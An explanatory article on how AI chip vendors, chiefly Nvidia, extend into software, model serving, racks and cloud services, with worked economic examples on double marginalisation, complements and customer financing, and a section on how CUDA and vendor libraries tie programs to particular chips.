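# Vertical integration by AI chip vendors: software, model serving and cloud services

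## What do AI chip vendors sell, and to whom?

AI chips are processors designed for the enormous volumes of simple arithmetic needed to train and run machine-learning models. A handful of companies sell them, and Nvidia sells far more than all the others combined. Each company also supplies software for programming the chips, engines that run trained models on them, whole racks of equipment and, in some cases, computing time in a data centre. Economists call it vertical integration when one firm carries out successive stages of production that separate firms could carry out. AI has many such stages, and when a chip vendor moves into another one, at least one of its customers is usually already working there.

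### From the chatbot down to the chip

Suppose a lawyer pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The application (the website or phone app the lawyer types in) adds the earlier conversation and some standing instructions, then sends all the text to a model. The lawyer's firm pays the application's owner, usually through a monthly subscription. If the owner doesn't have its own model, it pays a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word.

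The model is a very large file of numbers, and someone has to load it onto chips and run it to get an answer. The industry calls this inference, or model serving, and the program that does it is a serving engine. The engine splits the contract into tokens, runs them through the model, keeps intermediate results in memory to avoid repeating work for each new word, and returns the summary one token at a time. It also processes many users' requests together, because a chip that has fetched the model's numbers from memory can apply them to dozens of requests in little more time than it takes for one. Some of the most popular engines, including vLLM, are free and open source. Customers pay whoever runs the engine, which may be the model developer or a specialist such as Together AI that hosts other people's models and charges by the token.

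Two more pieces of software sit between the serving engine and the chip. A framework, most often PyTorch, lets programmers write a model as a series of mathematical operations without worrying much about which chip will run them. Low-level software, such as Nvidia's CUDA, then turns each operation into instructions for one particular kind of chip. Programmers pay for neither, and Nvidia recovers the cost of CUDA in the price of its chips. A cloud company supplies the machines that run all this software, along with the building, electricity and cooling. It charges by the hour for each chip or, with large customers, signs contracts that run for years.

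A large model does not fit on one chip, so many chips each hold part of it and exchange results for every token. The rack and the network that joins the chips are therefore as much a part of the computer as the processors are. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, assemble the racks and earn a margin on this work. The chip vendor designs the processor and pays others to make it. According to Akimitsu's study of supply chain concentration (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply all of the fast memory used in these chips.

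If each layer has a different owner, the lawyer's subscription money passes through four or five companies to reach the chip vendor. Often, though, one company owns several layers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 public documents about who supplies, funds and owns whom in AI. It concludes that the industry looks more like a network than a chain, since a firm can supply another in one relationship and buy from it in the next. The search for documents started from 36 organisations that provide AI models, including Nvidia and Huawei, which also sell AI chips.

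### The sellers

A merchant chip vendor sells chips to other companies rather than designing them for its own use. Nvidia began with graphics processors (GPUs) for video games, and AMD is its closest rival in GPUs. Intel, long the leading maker of ordinary server processors, has sold far fewer AI chips than either. Huawei sells its Ascend chips mainly in China, where US export controls have kept out Nvidia's best products. In its current forecast, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre processors there. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate, and sells much of its computing as a service. Groq and SambaNova are smaller American companies that design their own chips for running models.

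| Vendor | Chip | Rack or system | Low-level software | Serving software and models | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, Vera processor | NVL72 racks, NVLink and Spectrum-X networks | CUDA | TensorRT-LLM, Dynamo; Nemotron models | DGX Cloud, launched in 2023 on other companies' capacity |
| AMD | Instinct GPUs | Helios rack | ROCm | Mostly open-source engines | Small developer cloud, through partners |
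| Intel | Gaudi accelerators | Mostly left to server makers | oneAPI | OpenVINO | Small developer cloud |
| Huawei | Ascend | CloudMatrix | CANN | MindIE; Pangu models | Huawei Cloud |
| Cerebras | Wafer-Scale Engine | CS-3 | Own compiler | Own engine | Own inference cloud |
| Groq | Language Processing Unit | GroqRack | Own compiler | Own engine | GroqCloud |
| SambaNova | Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit | SambaNova racks | Own compiler | Own engine | SambaNova Cloud |

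The table has no column for frameworks because only Huawei has promoted its own, MindSpore. The other vendors adapt PyTorch to their chips. Huawei is also the only vendor in the table with a large general-purpose cloud.

Nvidia's move from selling single chips to selling complete racks has changed what its customers consider when they buy. A cloud operator now has to weigh network bandwidth, memory, power, cooling and software as well as GPU speed, because an expensive installation is worth its price only when the whole system stays busy (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

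### The buyers

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data-centre products, for the third quarter of its fiscal year 2027, which ended on 25 October 2026. Total revenue was about double that of a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of producing the goods, was 74.9% on a non-GAAP basis, which adjusts the standard accounting figures. Nvidia expects 71% to 72% in the following quarter. Blackwood points out that complete racks combine processors with memory, networking and other parts whose costs differ, so a vendor that sells more of the system may earn different margins on different parts.

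Nvidia sorts its data-centre customers into two groups. In May, Nvidia (2026) defined the hyperscale group as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. These hyperscalers are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and a few others. The second group, "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise", covers all other data-centre customers. It includes governments, ordinary businesses with their own data centres, and neoclouds, which are newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips, usually bought with borrowed money. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the US securities regulator, puts October-quarter revenue at $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from all other data-centre buyers, the latter nearly triple the figure a year earlier.

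Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, argued in August that growth no longer depends on a few giant technology companies. In *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, Estrada (2026) reports her forecast that customers beyond the hyperscalers would make up roughly half of data-centre revenue. Nvidia's *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides* show that the hyperscale share rose from about 48% in the quarter to April 2024 to about 69% in the quarter to October 2025, then fell to 55% by July 2026. That recent fall is large, but it mostly returns Nvidia to its customer mix of early 2024. The two groups are also less distinct than the accounts suggest, because Microsoft and Meta rent capacity from neoclouds, and a chip that CoreWeave buys may serve a hyperscaler.

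AI labs, the companies that develop the leading models, are hard to identify in this split because they mostly rent chips. Anthropic, for instance, gets its Nvidia chips through cloud providers, according to company highlights reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). The labs' spending still drives much of the demand. Kress put venture funding for AI at more than $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and estimated that roughly 70% of it goes to computing, including cloud rental as well as chips. In a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Nvidia Revenues Jump 106 Percent to $96.2 Billion*, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said the same month that a single lab had driven the build-out a year earlier and that several were now growing in parallel.

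Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and was its public voice for 33 years, resigned as president, chief executive and director on 12 November 2026. Kress, who remains chief financial officer, is interim chief executive while the board looks for a successor. On the next earnings call, the board's chair, Harvey Jones, ruled out Huang's return as chief executive (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

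### How concentrated the trade is

Nvidia does not name its largest customers, but US rules require it to disclose their share of its revenue. One direct customer accounted for 16% of revenue in the quarter to July 2026, and three customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% over the half-year, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). The money owed to Nvidia was more concentrated than its revenue. The company disclosed in its report for that quarter that five direct customers owed 70% of the total.

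These numbers cover direct customers, the companies that buy from Nvidia first, so they can't be read as the shares of particular hyperscalers. Direct customers include distributors, server makers, cloud providers and AI model makers, and a server maker may build racks for several cloud providers. For fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Its dependence on a few final buyers could therefore be weaker or stronger than the disclosed percentages.

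Akimitsu gives one supplier about 86% of the market for AI accelerators (another name for AI chips), an analyst estimate for 2025 that the paper reports as of July 2026. Akimitsu does not name the supplier, but only Nvidia sells on that scale. Market concentration is usually measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and an 86% share contributes about 7,400 by itself. Akimitsu's index is 1,410 for cloud infrastructure, where the top three companies hold 63%, and about 1,150 for the use of leading AI models. When Nvidia expands from chips into these markets, it therefore moves from a market it dominates into ones where several large firms compete. Its dominance in chips depends on how the market is defined. If an estimate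 counts only chips sold to outside customers, including those that Google and Amazon make for themselves would lower Nvidia's share.

Custom accelerators are AI chips designed by or for a cloud company or AI lab. Google has its TPU, Amazon its Trainium, and Microsoft and Meta have designs of their own. All four still buy from Nvidia, and Google's cloud rents out Nvidia's newest racks alongside TPUs. Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme lets other companies' chips plug into the network inside an Nvidia rack, so Nvidia can sell the surrounding equipment even when a customer uses a competing processor. TechPowerUp lists an expanded partnership with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek for this purpose.

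### Building, buying and tying

A chip vendor can enter another layer by building a product for it, buying a company already there, or forming ties with one through a contract or shareholding.

Nvidia develops its own open models, including Nemotron, as well as driving software. For this work it rents computing from cloud companies, some of which are also its customers. Its commitments for these rentals stood at $29 billion in July 2026. Nvidia tends to pair its software with its hardware. OpenShell, its open-source software for running AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), comes with a recommended design in which Nvidia's GPUs run the model, its Vera processors run the agent and its network processors monitor the agent's behaviour.

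An acquisition can bring a vendor a layer's users as well as its product. In the October quarter Nvidia announced an agreement to acquire Hugging Face, the site where developers publish and download open models. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence from Groq rather than buying the company outright, but its accounts list the amount it still owed ($3.9 billion in January 2026 and $986 million in July) as "accrued purchase consideration", a term accountants normally use for the price of an acquisition.

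Contracts and shareholdings create partial integration, the kind that has grown fastest. Nvidia's holdings in mostly private companies rose from $3.8 billion in July 2025 to $47.9 billion a year later. By then it held about the same amount in listed companies and had conditionally promised a further $25 billion to AI model makers, firms that finance data centres and other private companies. Most of the companies named in such deals buy or fund Nvidia's chips, but Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* also lists a $5 billion investment in Intel, a rival. Nvidia also guarantees the data-centre leases of some cloud companies. Thurrott reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley has called the business "balance sheet-as-a-service", because so much revenue comes from a few big customers and Nvidia funds some of them. A cloud company in which Nvidia owns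 shares still sets its own prices and may still order from AMD, but Nvidia now benefits from that company's growth through both chip sales and its shares, and could lose a customer and an investment if the company fails.

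## Why would a chip vendor enter its customers' businesses?

Renting out AI chips is much less profitable than selling them. In October 2025 the news site The Information reported that Oracle had made a gross margin of about 14% on renting out Nvidia servers in the quarter to August. Later that month Oracle told investors to expect gross margins of 30% to 40% from its AI data centres. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 73.4% for the quarter to October 2025. A company earning that much on chips would seem to have little reason to take on its customers' work.

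Comparing percentages overstates the gap, because a vendor that rented out its own chips would get them at production cost. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), in August, Huang said that a data centre drawing a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, now costs around $60 billion, of which about $40 billion can go to Nvidia. At a 75% margin, Nvidia makes a gross profit of $30 billion on that sale, and its customers pay in about two months. If it kept the equipment to rent out, it would forgo the $40 billion, spend another $20 billion on everything else, and then collect rent for several years. As long as it could have sold those chips, it would be no better off than a cloud company that had paid full price for them.

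So a vendor needs some further reason to enter its customers' businesses. In nearly all the explanations that vendors and economists give, doing so helps the vendor sell more chips or charge more for each one.

### Designing the parts together

When the parts of a system depend closely on one another, one company may design them better than several can. Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor made the best-known version of this argument in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003). In a modular product, each part connects to the rest through a fixed interface, so separate companies can make the parts without consulting one another. But the fixed interface also rules out improvements that require changing the parts on both sides of it. Christensen and Raynor argued that this is a serious handicap while a product still falls short of what its users need, so integrated companies do best then. Once the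 product is good enough for most people, they stop paying extra for performance, and makers of standard parts win on price and choice. IBM designed almost everything in its early mainframes, while PC makers later assembled their machines from other companies' parts.

AI computing is still much closer to the early mainframe. A faster network inside a rack lets engineers split a model across processors in ways that would otherwise leave them waiting, but only if someone rewrites the serving engine to use it. Huang told analysts that Nvidia had to rework its software and its whole supply chain to build the first rack that joins 72 GPUs. Huawei has an even stronger reason to integrate, because US export controls keep it from the best chip manufacturing. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend processors to compensate for the lower performance of each one. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated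 in 2025 that this system drew about four times the power of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack.

Nvidia calls its approach "extreme codesign". On the August call, Kress credited it with 30 times the output per megawatt of the previous generation and a cost per token 35 times lower. These are Nvidia's own figures, and a company blog post two days earlier used "up to 30x" in its headline. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of codesign from those of newer processors and memory.

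A vendor that designs more of the system can also sell more of it. Nvidia estimates that its potential revenue per gigawatt of data-centre capacity has risen from $18 billion with Hopper chips to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, which adds Nvidia's own central processor, several kinds of network and an accelerator based on Groq's technology. Huang put the total cost of a gigawatt at about $30 billion five years ago. If these rough numbers are right, Nvidia's share of the spending rose from about 60% to 67%, so most of the growth in its revenue per gigawatt came from data centres getting more expensive.

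The theory explains well why a vendor would sell racks, networks and software, but it explains much less well why one would own a cloud, since a good design works just as well in a customer's building. Analysts from the research firm Forrester, who attended Nvidia's GTC conference in 2026, described its vertical integration as deliberate and meant to make large installations repeatable, but they also noted that Nvidia opens its reference designs to partners at every layer. Huang said that customers can still mix and match parts, though most lack the skills or the desire to do so. That claim serves Nvidia's interests, and it does not hold for the hyperscalers, which run their own chips beside Nvidia's. The theory also gives no way to measure when a product is "good enough". Apple still sells tightly integrated phones years after most phones became good enough for most people, so nobody can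 say with confidence when the advantage in AI will pass to makers of standard parts.

### When two firms each add a markup

A vendor may also want to enter the next stage because the company already there charges too much. Economists call this problem double marginalisation. It arises when two successive firms can both price above cost, and Joseph Spengler set it out in 1950.

Suppose one chip vendor sells to one cloud company, which rents the chips to users. At a rental price of P, users want 100 − P units. Each unit costs the vendor 20 to make, and the cloud company's only cost is the chips. If the cloud company pays w per chip, its profit is (P − w)(100 − P), which is greatest when P is halfway between w and 100. It then needs (100 − w)/2 chips. The vendor anticipates this and sets w at 60, which maximises its own profit of (w − 20)(100 − w)/2. The cloud company adds a markup and charges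 80. Users rent 20 units, the vendor earns 800 and the cloud company earns 400.

A single firm that owned both stages would maximise (P − 20)(100 − P). It would charge 60, rent out 40 units and earn 1,600. Users would pay less and rent more than they do with separate firms, and combined profit would be 400 higher. Separate firms charge more because each ignores how its markup reduces the other's profit. When the cloud raises its price and loses a user, it considers only its own lost margin of 20, not the vendor's lost margin of 40.

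The two firms could get the same result with a contract under which the vendor sells chips at their cost of 20 and charges the cloud a fixed fee. The fee doesn't depend on how many chips the cloud buys, so it doesn't change the most profitable rental price, and the cloud charges 60, as a single owner would. The cloud earns 1,600 before the fee. Any fee between 800 and 1,200 leaves both companies at least as well off as before.

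| Arrangement | Price per chip | Price to users | Units | Vendor's profit | Cloud's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, simple price | 60 | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| One firm | none | 60 | 40 | not separate | not separate | 1,600 |
| Two firms, fixed fee of 1,000 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Many competing clouds | 60 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |

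Ownership therefore makes sense only where such contracts fail. One problem is that the vendor must set the fee before it knows what the cloud will earn, and the cloud owes the fee even if it attracts no users. A customer that gets chips at cost may also resell them. If the vendor offered the same terms to several clouds, competition among them could push the rental price down towards 20 and leave them all unable to pay the fee. A share of the cloud's revenue avoids some of these problems, and Nvidia has begun to ask for one.

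The last row of the table matters more for Nvidia than the second. If competition keeps clouds from adding a markup, the vendor charges 60 and collects all 1,600 without owning a cloud. This is the core of the one-monopoly-profit argument, which holds that a monopolist gains nothing by taking over a competitive neighbouring stage. Competition among clouds also gives a chip vendor a motive to help new ones get started. Real cloud markets fall between the first row and the last, because three companies hold most of the business but a growing number of neoclouds compete with them for AI work.

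Double marginalisation is a weak motive while chips are scarce. All of the gain in the example comes from making and renting out 20 more units, so a vendor that can't make them gains nothing by merging. On the August call, Kress said that Nvidia could supply roughly 70% growth in the fiscal year to January 2028, but that customers' forecasts pointed to far faster growth. She expected supply to stay short at least until the end of that fiscal year. Wheatley reports that she has since raised the growth forecast to 75%.

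The simple example leaves out a drawback of merging, which is that a cloud owned by a chip vendor may be stuck with that vendor's chips. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem one layer up, where a developer licenses an AI model to a company that adapts it for users, and a rival developer appears in the second period. Merging the first two firms removes the licence fee between them, which encourages more adaptation, but commits them to the incumbent's model even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. The merger raises profits and benefits consumers when experience with the incumbent's model makes later adaptation much cheaper, but it can leave everyone worse off when that effect is weak. The paper assumes that the merged firm never buys from the rival, which is stricter than real life (Google's cloud offers Nvidia chips alongside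 its own), but a chip vendor's cloud would face the same pressure to use its owner's products.

### Giving away what goes with the chip

Two products are complements when buyers use them together, so that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. In *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that smart companies try to make their products' complements as cheap as possible. Ideally, the complement becomes a commodity, which many competitors sell in indistinguishable versions for little more than it costs them. Microsoft did this to the PC by licensing its operating system to every manufacturer that wanted it. The manufacturers competed away their profit margins, and each cheap PC needed a copy of Microsoft's software. Spolsky used the same logic to explain why companies such as IBM, Sun and Hewlett-Packard paid programmers to write free software.

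An AI chip is useless without software and a model to run on it. Suppose that, in the earlier example with many competing clouds, each unit of computing also requires a model licence costing 20. Because users care about the total price, the vendor's best chip price is now 50. The total comes to 70, users take 30 units, and the vendor's profit falls from 1,600 to 900. A free model of the same quality would bring profit back to 1,600, so the vendor would gain from developing one if it spent less than 700.

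Open models create demand for chips, and Nvidia releases many of them. In September, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the company had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the site, which more than 18 million people use to share some 3 million models. Huang counted more than 500 models and 250 datasets that Nvidia had released there. The announcement presents the releases and the purchase as a way to widen access to AI and keep leadership in the field from concentrating in a few hands, and it doesn't mention demand for chips. Huang was more direct a week earlier, when an analyst asked whether the spread of open models would help or hurt Nvidia. He said that nearly all of them run on Nvidia's hardware because it is everywhere.

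Giving away software or models to increase demand for chips makes more sense for a vendor with a large market share, because the benefit is shared with every other company whose products work with them. A vendor with most of the market gets most of the extra demand, whereas one with a tenth of the market would be paying mainly to help its larger rival. Nvidia can therefore expect to benefit even if, as Huang promises, nobody will need its chips to use Hugging Face. A small vendor has more reason to improve open-source software that others already maintain than to train a large model and give it away.

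Spolsky described a particular difficulty for hardware companies in the same Joel on Software essay. A thin layer of code can make hardware interchangeable by letting programs run on any machine, he wrote, but software is much harder to make interchangeable because small differences between programs make people reluctant to switch. His example was the video chip maker, which is mainly what Nvidia was in 2002. Microsoft's DirectX let games run on anyone's graphics chip, but a chip maker had no way to make one hit game interchangeable with another. A similar difficulty applies to free AI models, which make computing cheaper to use only if people accept them as substitutes for paid ones.

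If people do accept Nvidia's open models, those models could hurt some of its largest customers. The companies that sell paid models are among the biggest users of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia told investors in August that it had put nearly $50 billion into leading AI labs. A good free model lowers the price those labs can charge. Huang told the analyst that the world needs both kinds and that use of both is soaring. That may well be true while computing is scarce, but it doesn't address what happens to Nvidia's investments if open models take a large part of the labs' business. For now, Nvidia's open models are mostly used where the labs' services are hard to use. Forrester saw Nemotron as a product for companies and governments that need to run and control a model themselves, and classed it among several "demand stabilizers" that turn occasional experiments into steady use of computing. Amazon,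 which has models of its own, has agreed to offer Nemotron through its cloud as part of a deal to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs.

### Helping people buy

Some customers want chips but can't raise the money. Kress said on the August call that the leading AI labs' sales are growing fast, but that they lack the credit ratings and decades-long contracts that lenders expect from anyone building a data centre. Nvidia has responded by investing in labs, backing their obligations and recruiting outside lenders. Jon Peddie Research (2026) describes two such deals from August: a partnership with six Wall Street firms to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure, and up to $105 billion of credit support to help OpenAI lease a data centre in Ohio.

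A chip vendor can accept risks that a bank would refuse. Suppose a chip sells for 100 and costs 25 to make, and a customer with doubtful credit wants to pay later. A bank that lends the customer 100 loses 100 if the customer defaults, so it needs to be nearly certain of repayment. A vendor that sells on credit loses only the 25 it spent making the chip. Ignoring interest, the vendor comes out ahead on average if the chance of being paid is better than one in four. For the same reason, car and aircraft makers have financed their own customers for a century.

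The argument fails if another customer would have paid cash for the same chip, because the vendor then gives up 100 by selling on credit, just as the bank does by lending. Nvidia says it can't meet demand, so it could presumably sell this year's chips without helping anyone pay for them. Its financing makes more sense as an attempt to secure sales in later years and sites for its chips. Huang estimates that land with a large power supply takes two or three years to secure. Whoever supplies the first chips at a site is well placed to supply the replacements. The Ohio campus will house only Nvidia equipment, and Kress pointed out that it could go through several generations of chips over 20 years.

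Kress acknowledged that some people would call this circular financing, in which a supplier funds customers who then buy its products. She argued that the labs' demand is real and that Nvidia's risk is limited because other customers could take over the equipment. The second point is sound if one lab fails while the rest of the industry prospers. But if demand for AI computing falls everywhere, few customers will want the equipment, and Nvidia will lose chip sales at the same time. Kress expected labs that need this kind of help to account for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business next year.

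### Depending less on the giants

The hyperscalers are good customers, and Kress expected the five largest to raise their capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. But they are also the customers best able to do without Nvidia. A company that can design its own chips can use that threat to ask for a lower price on Nvidia's, even if it never builds many. A vendor that sells to a few such buyers has reason to look for other customers who can't design their own.

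Nvidia has been open about wanting customers beyond the hyperscalers. In August its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, described a huge market of such customers with "no interest in designing their own custom silicon", and said that Nvidia had helped CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale build entire businesses. Neoclouds expect to have 8 gigawatts of capacity installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. Governments are another source of growth. Kress argued that a country will give land and power to a regional cloud company in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler. Nvidia's sales to governments, mostly through these regional companies, more than tripled in a year.

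All this gives Nvidia a reason to enter the cloud business through other companies, with designs, investments and guarantees, rather than under its own name. "We don't own a cloud ourselves," Kress said, calling Nvidia a neutral partner to every neocloud. Her statement about ownership is narrowly accurate, but the claim of neutrality is harder to believe because Nvidia owns shares in some neoclouds and not in others.

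The strategy has also progressed less than Nvidia's customer categories suggest, because hyperscalers rent part of the neoclouds' capacity. Some of the labs Nvidia funds may also come to need it less. On the August call, Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked Huang why Nvidia was investing so heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic when both were designing their own chips. OpenAI had just compared its chip, Jalapeño, favourably with Nvidia's Blackwell. Huang answered that such chips are built to run models in one company's service, while Nvidia's handle every stage of AI work in any cloud, and he was completely confident that the labs would keep buying. Arya's question is still a good one, because the investment that makes a lab a larger customer also makes it large enough to justify the cost of designing a chip.

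### Learning by doing, and proof for doubters

Some faults appear only when thousands of chips run together for weeks. If each cable fails about once a year, a large cluster will have cable failures every day. A network that is fast in tests can also clog when every processor sends its results at the same moment. The company operating the system finds these problems first. Xu and colleagues build their model around a related effect, in which the company that deploys an AI model, rather than its developer, accumulates the knowledge that makes later work cheaper. A chip vendor that only sells hardware leaves much of this knowledge with its customers, who may not want to share it if they are designing chips themselves.

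Nvidia runs large systems for its own development work. Kress named pay and the cost of this computing as the two main reasons for a 10% rise in operating expenses in a single quarter. But a vendor can learn from its own engineers' use of such systems without selling computing or competing for outside users. Selling a service teaches it more only if outsiders do things its engineers would never think of, such as sending a million short requests in the same minute. Vendors often claim this benefit, but none of them publishes what it learned or how a chip changed as a result, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it is worth.

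A new chip company has a more pressing reason to run a cloud. A customer who wants to try an unfamiliar chip has to buy a rack, find space and power for it, and adapt software to it before learning whether it works. Few will do that for a company that may not survive. If the vendor installs the chips itself and sells access by the token, the customer can test them in an afternoon for a few dollars. Cerebras particularly needed to make its chips easy to try because, according to its 2024 prospectus, a single customer, the Abu Dhabi company G42, supplied 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year. It opened its inference service that August.

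Such a service demonstrates a chip's speed better than its cost. Anyone can measure how fast the answers arrive, and Groq built its reputation that way for nearly two years before Nvidia licensed its technology. But customers see only the price of tokens, which a vendor eager for attention can set below what it spends on producing them. The vendor should also have less reason to run the service once buyers trust its chip, because it can then sell the chip for cash and leave the data centers to them. Nvidia doesn't need such proof, since its chips run in every major cloud. It has now put Groq's technology into its own rack, which it sells to clouds, with Nebius as the first customer.

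### The case for staying out

However, a large rental business would lower a chip vendor's average margin even if it added to total profit, and investors watch that percentage closely. Nvidia's margin is already forecast to fall to between 71% and 72%, which Kress blamed on the price of memory. Kress expected only a partial recovery, to 72% or 73%, after price increases take effect early next year. If a rental business lowered the average further, investors might struggle to tell a costly expansion from a weakening chip business.

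Moving into other layers also ties up money that the chip business needs. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Nvidia can carry more of this than anyone else, having made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in that quarter and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. A start-up that fills a data centre with its own chips lacks such profits, and it gets no cash from selling the racks it keeps. For Nvidia, the greater worry is that the risks coincide. According to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, its strategy has secured demand, power and customers but left it more exposed to partners who may fail to pay. Investors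 seem to have noticed, as Nvidia's shares had risen 12% in 2026 by late August, about a fifth as much as a leading index of chip makers, according to Jon Peddie Research.

Running a cloud service is also unfamiliar work for a chip company, which is used to selling a few very large orders to engineers who know what they want. A cloud company has to provide support at night, bill thousands of small customers, negotiate with electricity suppliers and keep making money from old equipment after newer chips come out. Forrester called Nvidia's strategy sound but thought the company still had to prove that its "AI factories", its term for data centres built around its systems, could be not only elegantly designed but also operated predictably.

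Customers may also object to buying from a competitor. Hyperscalers still supply more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and a vendor's cloud would compete with them. AMD planned around this risk when it agreed in 2024 to buy ZT Systems, a maker of servers for large clouds, for $4.9 billion. It announced at the same time that it would look for a buyer for the factories. It kept the engineers who design racks and sold the manufacturing business to Sanmina the following year, so that it could offer complete systems without competing against the server makers that build with its chips.

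## How does vendor software tie programs to a chip?

PyTorch runs on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Huawei and Google, but a PyTorch program that runs quickly on one vendor's chip can run slowly or fail on another's. The cause is usually several layers below the programmer's code.

### One multiplication, from Python to the chip

A language model spends most of its computing time multiplying large matrices, or tables of numbers. In PyTorch, one such step can be as short as `y = x @ W`, which doesn't refer to any chip. If x holds 8,192 numbers for each of 4,096 tokens, and W is an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix of the model's weights, the step takes about 550 billion additions and multiplications.

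PyTorch first checks which device holds the matrices and what number format they use, then calls the matching function. On an Nvidia GPU this function usually calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, while on an AMD GPU it calls AMD's equivalent, hipBLASLt or rocBLAS. AMD's version of PyTorch also accepts "cuda" as the device name, so programmers may not need to change scripts written for Nvidia GPUs.

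The library contains many kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, and picks one to suit the shape of the matrices and the model of GPU. PyTorch also has a compiler that can generate a new kernel combining the multiplication with the steps around it.

The kernel is the part that depends most on the specific chip. It divides the result into tiles and assigns each tile to one of the chip's processing units. With tiles of 128 by 256 numbers, the result in this example has 1,024 tiles. Nvidia's H100 has 132 processing units, so it needs eight rounds, and its units are busy 97% of the time. AMD's MI300X has 304 smaller units and needs four rounds, but the last round has only 112 tiles, so its units are busy 84% of the time. A programmer tuning for the AMD chip would choose another tile size or split the leftover work differently. The kernel must also fetch the next pieces of x and W from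 memory while the chip multiplies the current ones, and the best timing depends on the size and speed of each chip's memories. At the lowest level, the two companies' chips use entirely different machine instructions.

Nvidia's own chips differ enough between generations to cause the same trouble. FlashAttention is a popular kernel for the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. Its second version reached up to 73% of the A100's theoretical speed but only 35% of the H100's, according to Jay Shah, Tri Dao and colleagues in *FlashAttention-3* (2024). Their rewrite for the H100 reached 75%, but it came nearly two years after the chip went on sale.

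| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Huawei | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix arithmetic | cuBLAS | hipBLASLt, rocBLAS | CANN operator library | XLA compiler generates the code |
| Language for custom kernels | CUDA C++ | HIP | Ascend C | Pallas |
| Exchange of data between chips | NCCL | RCCL | HCCL | Part of XLA |

### What has accumulated around CUDA

Before CUDA, scientists who wanted to calculate on a graphics chip (GPU) had to write the problem as if they were drawing a picture, storing their numbers as pixel colours. Ian Buck developed Brook, a more natural language for these calculations, as a doctoral student at Stanford, then joined Nvidia to work on CUDA. Nvidia announced CUDA in November 2006 and released the first toolkit in 2007. It let people program a GPU in C with a few additions, and it came with libraries for matrix arithmetic and Fourier transforms. It also worked on cheap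 gaming cards, so students could learn it on a computer they already owned.

Nvidia had built all this mainly for scientific computing. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep-learning boom, on two gaming cards, using kernels Krizhevsky had written in CUDA. Two years later Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of ready-made kernels for neural networks. Its developers reported that adding it to Caffe, then a popular framework, made a standard model 36% faster. After that, few researchers had reason to write such kernels themselves, and the frameworks came to depend on Nvidia's.

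The CUDA language itself is easy to imitate. AMD's version, HIP, copies it almost function by function (`cudaMalloc` becomes `hipMalloc`), and a free program makes most of the substitutions. AMD reported in 2016 that one developer had moved Caffe's 55,000 lines to HIP in less than a week, with 99.6% of the code needing no manual changes.

The software and knowledge that people have built around CUDA over nearly twenty years are much harder to imitate. Nvidia's libraries contain kernels that its engineers have tuned for one chip after another, and its profiling tools show programmers where a kernel is losing time. Researchers usually publish new methods with code for Nvidia GPUs because those are the GPUs they have. A company hiring GPU programmers will mostly find people who learned on CUDA, and when they hit an obscure error message, somebody has probably already posted the answer online.

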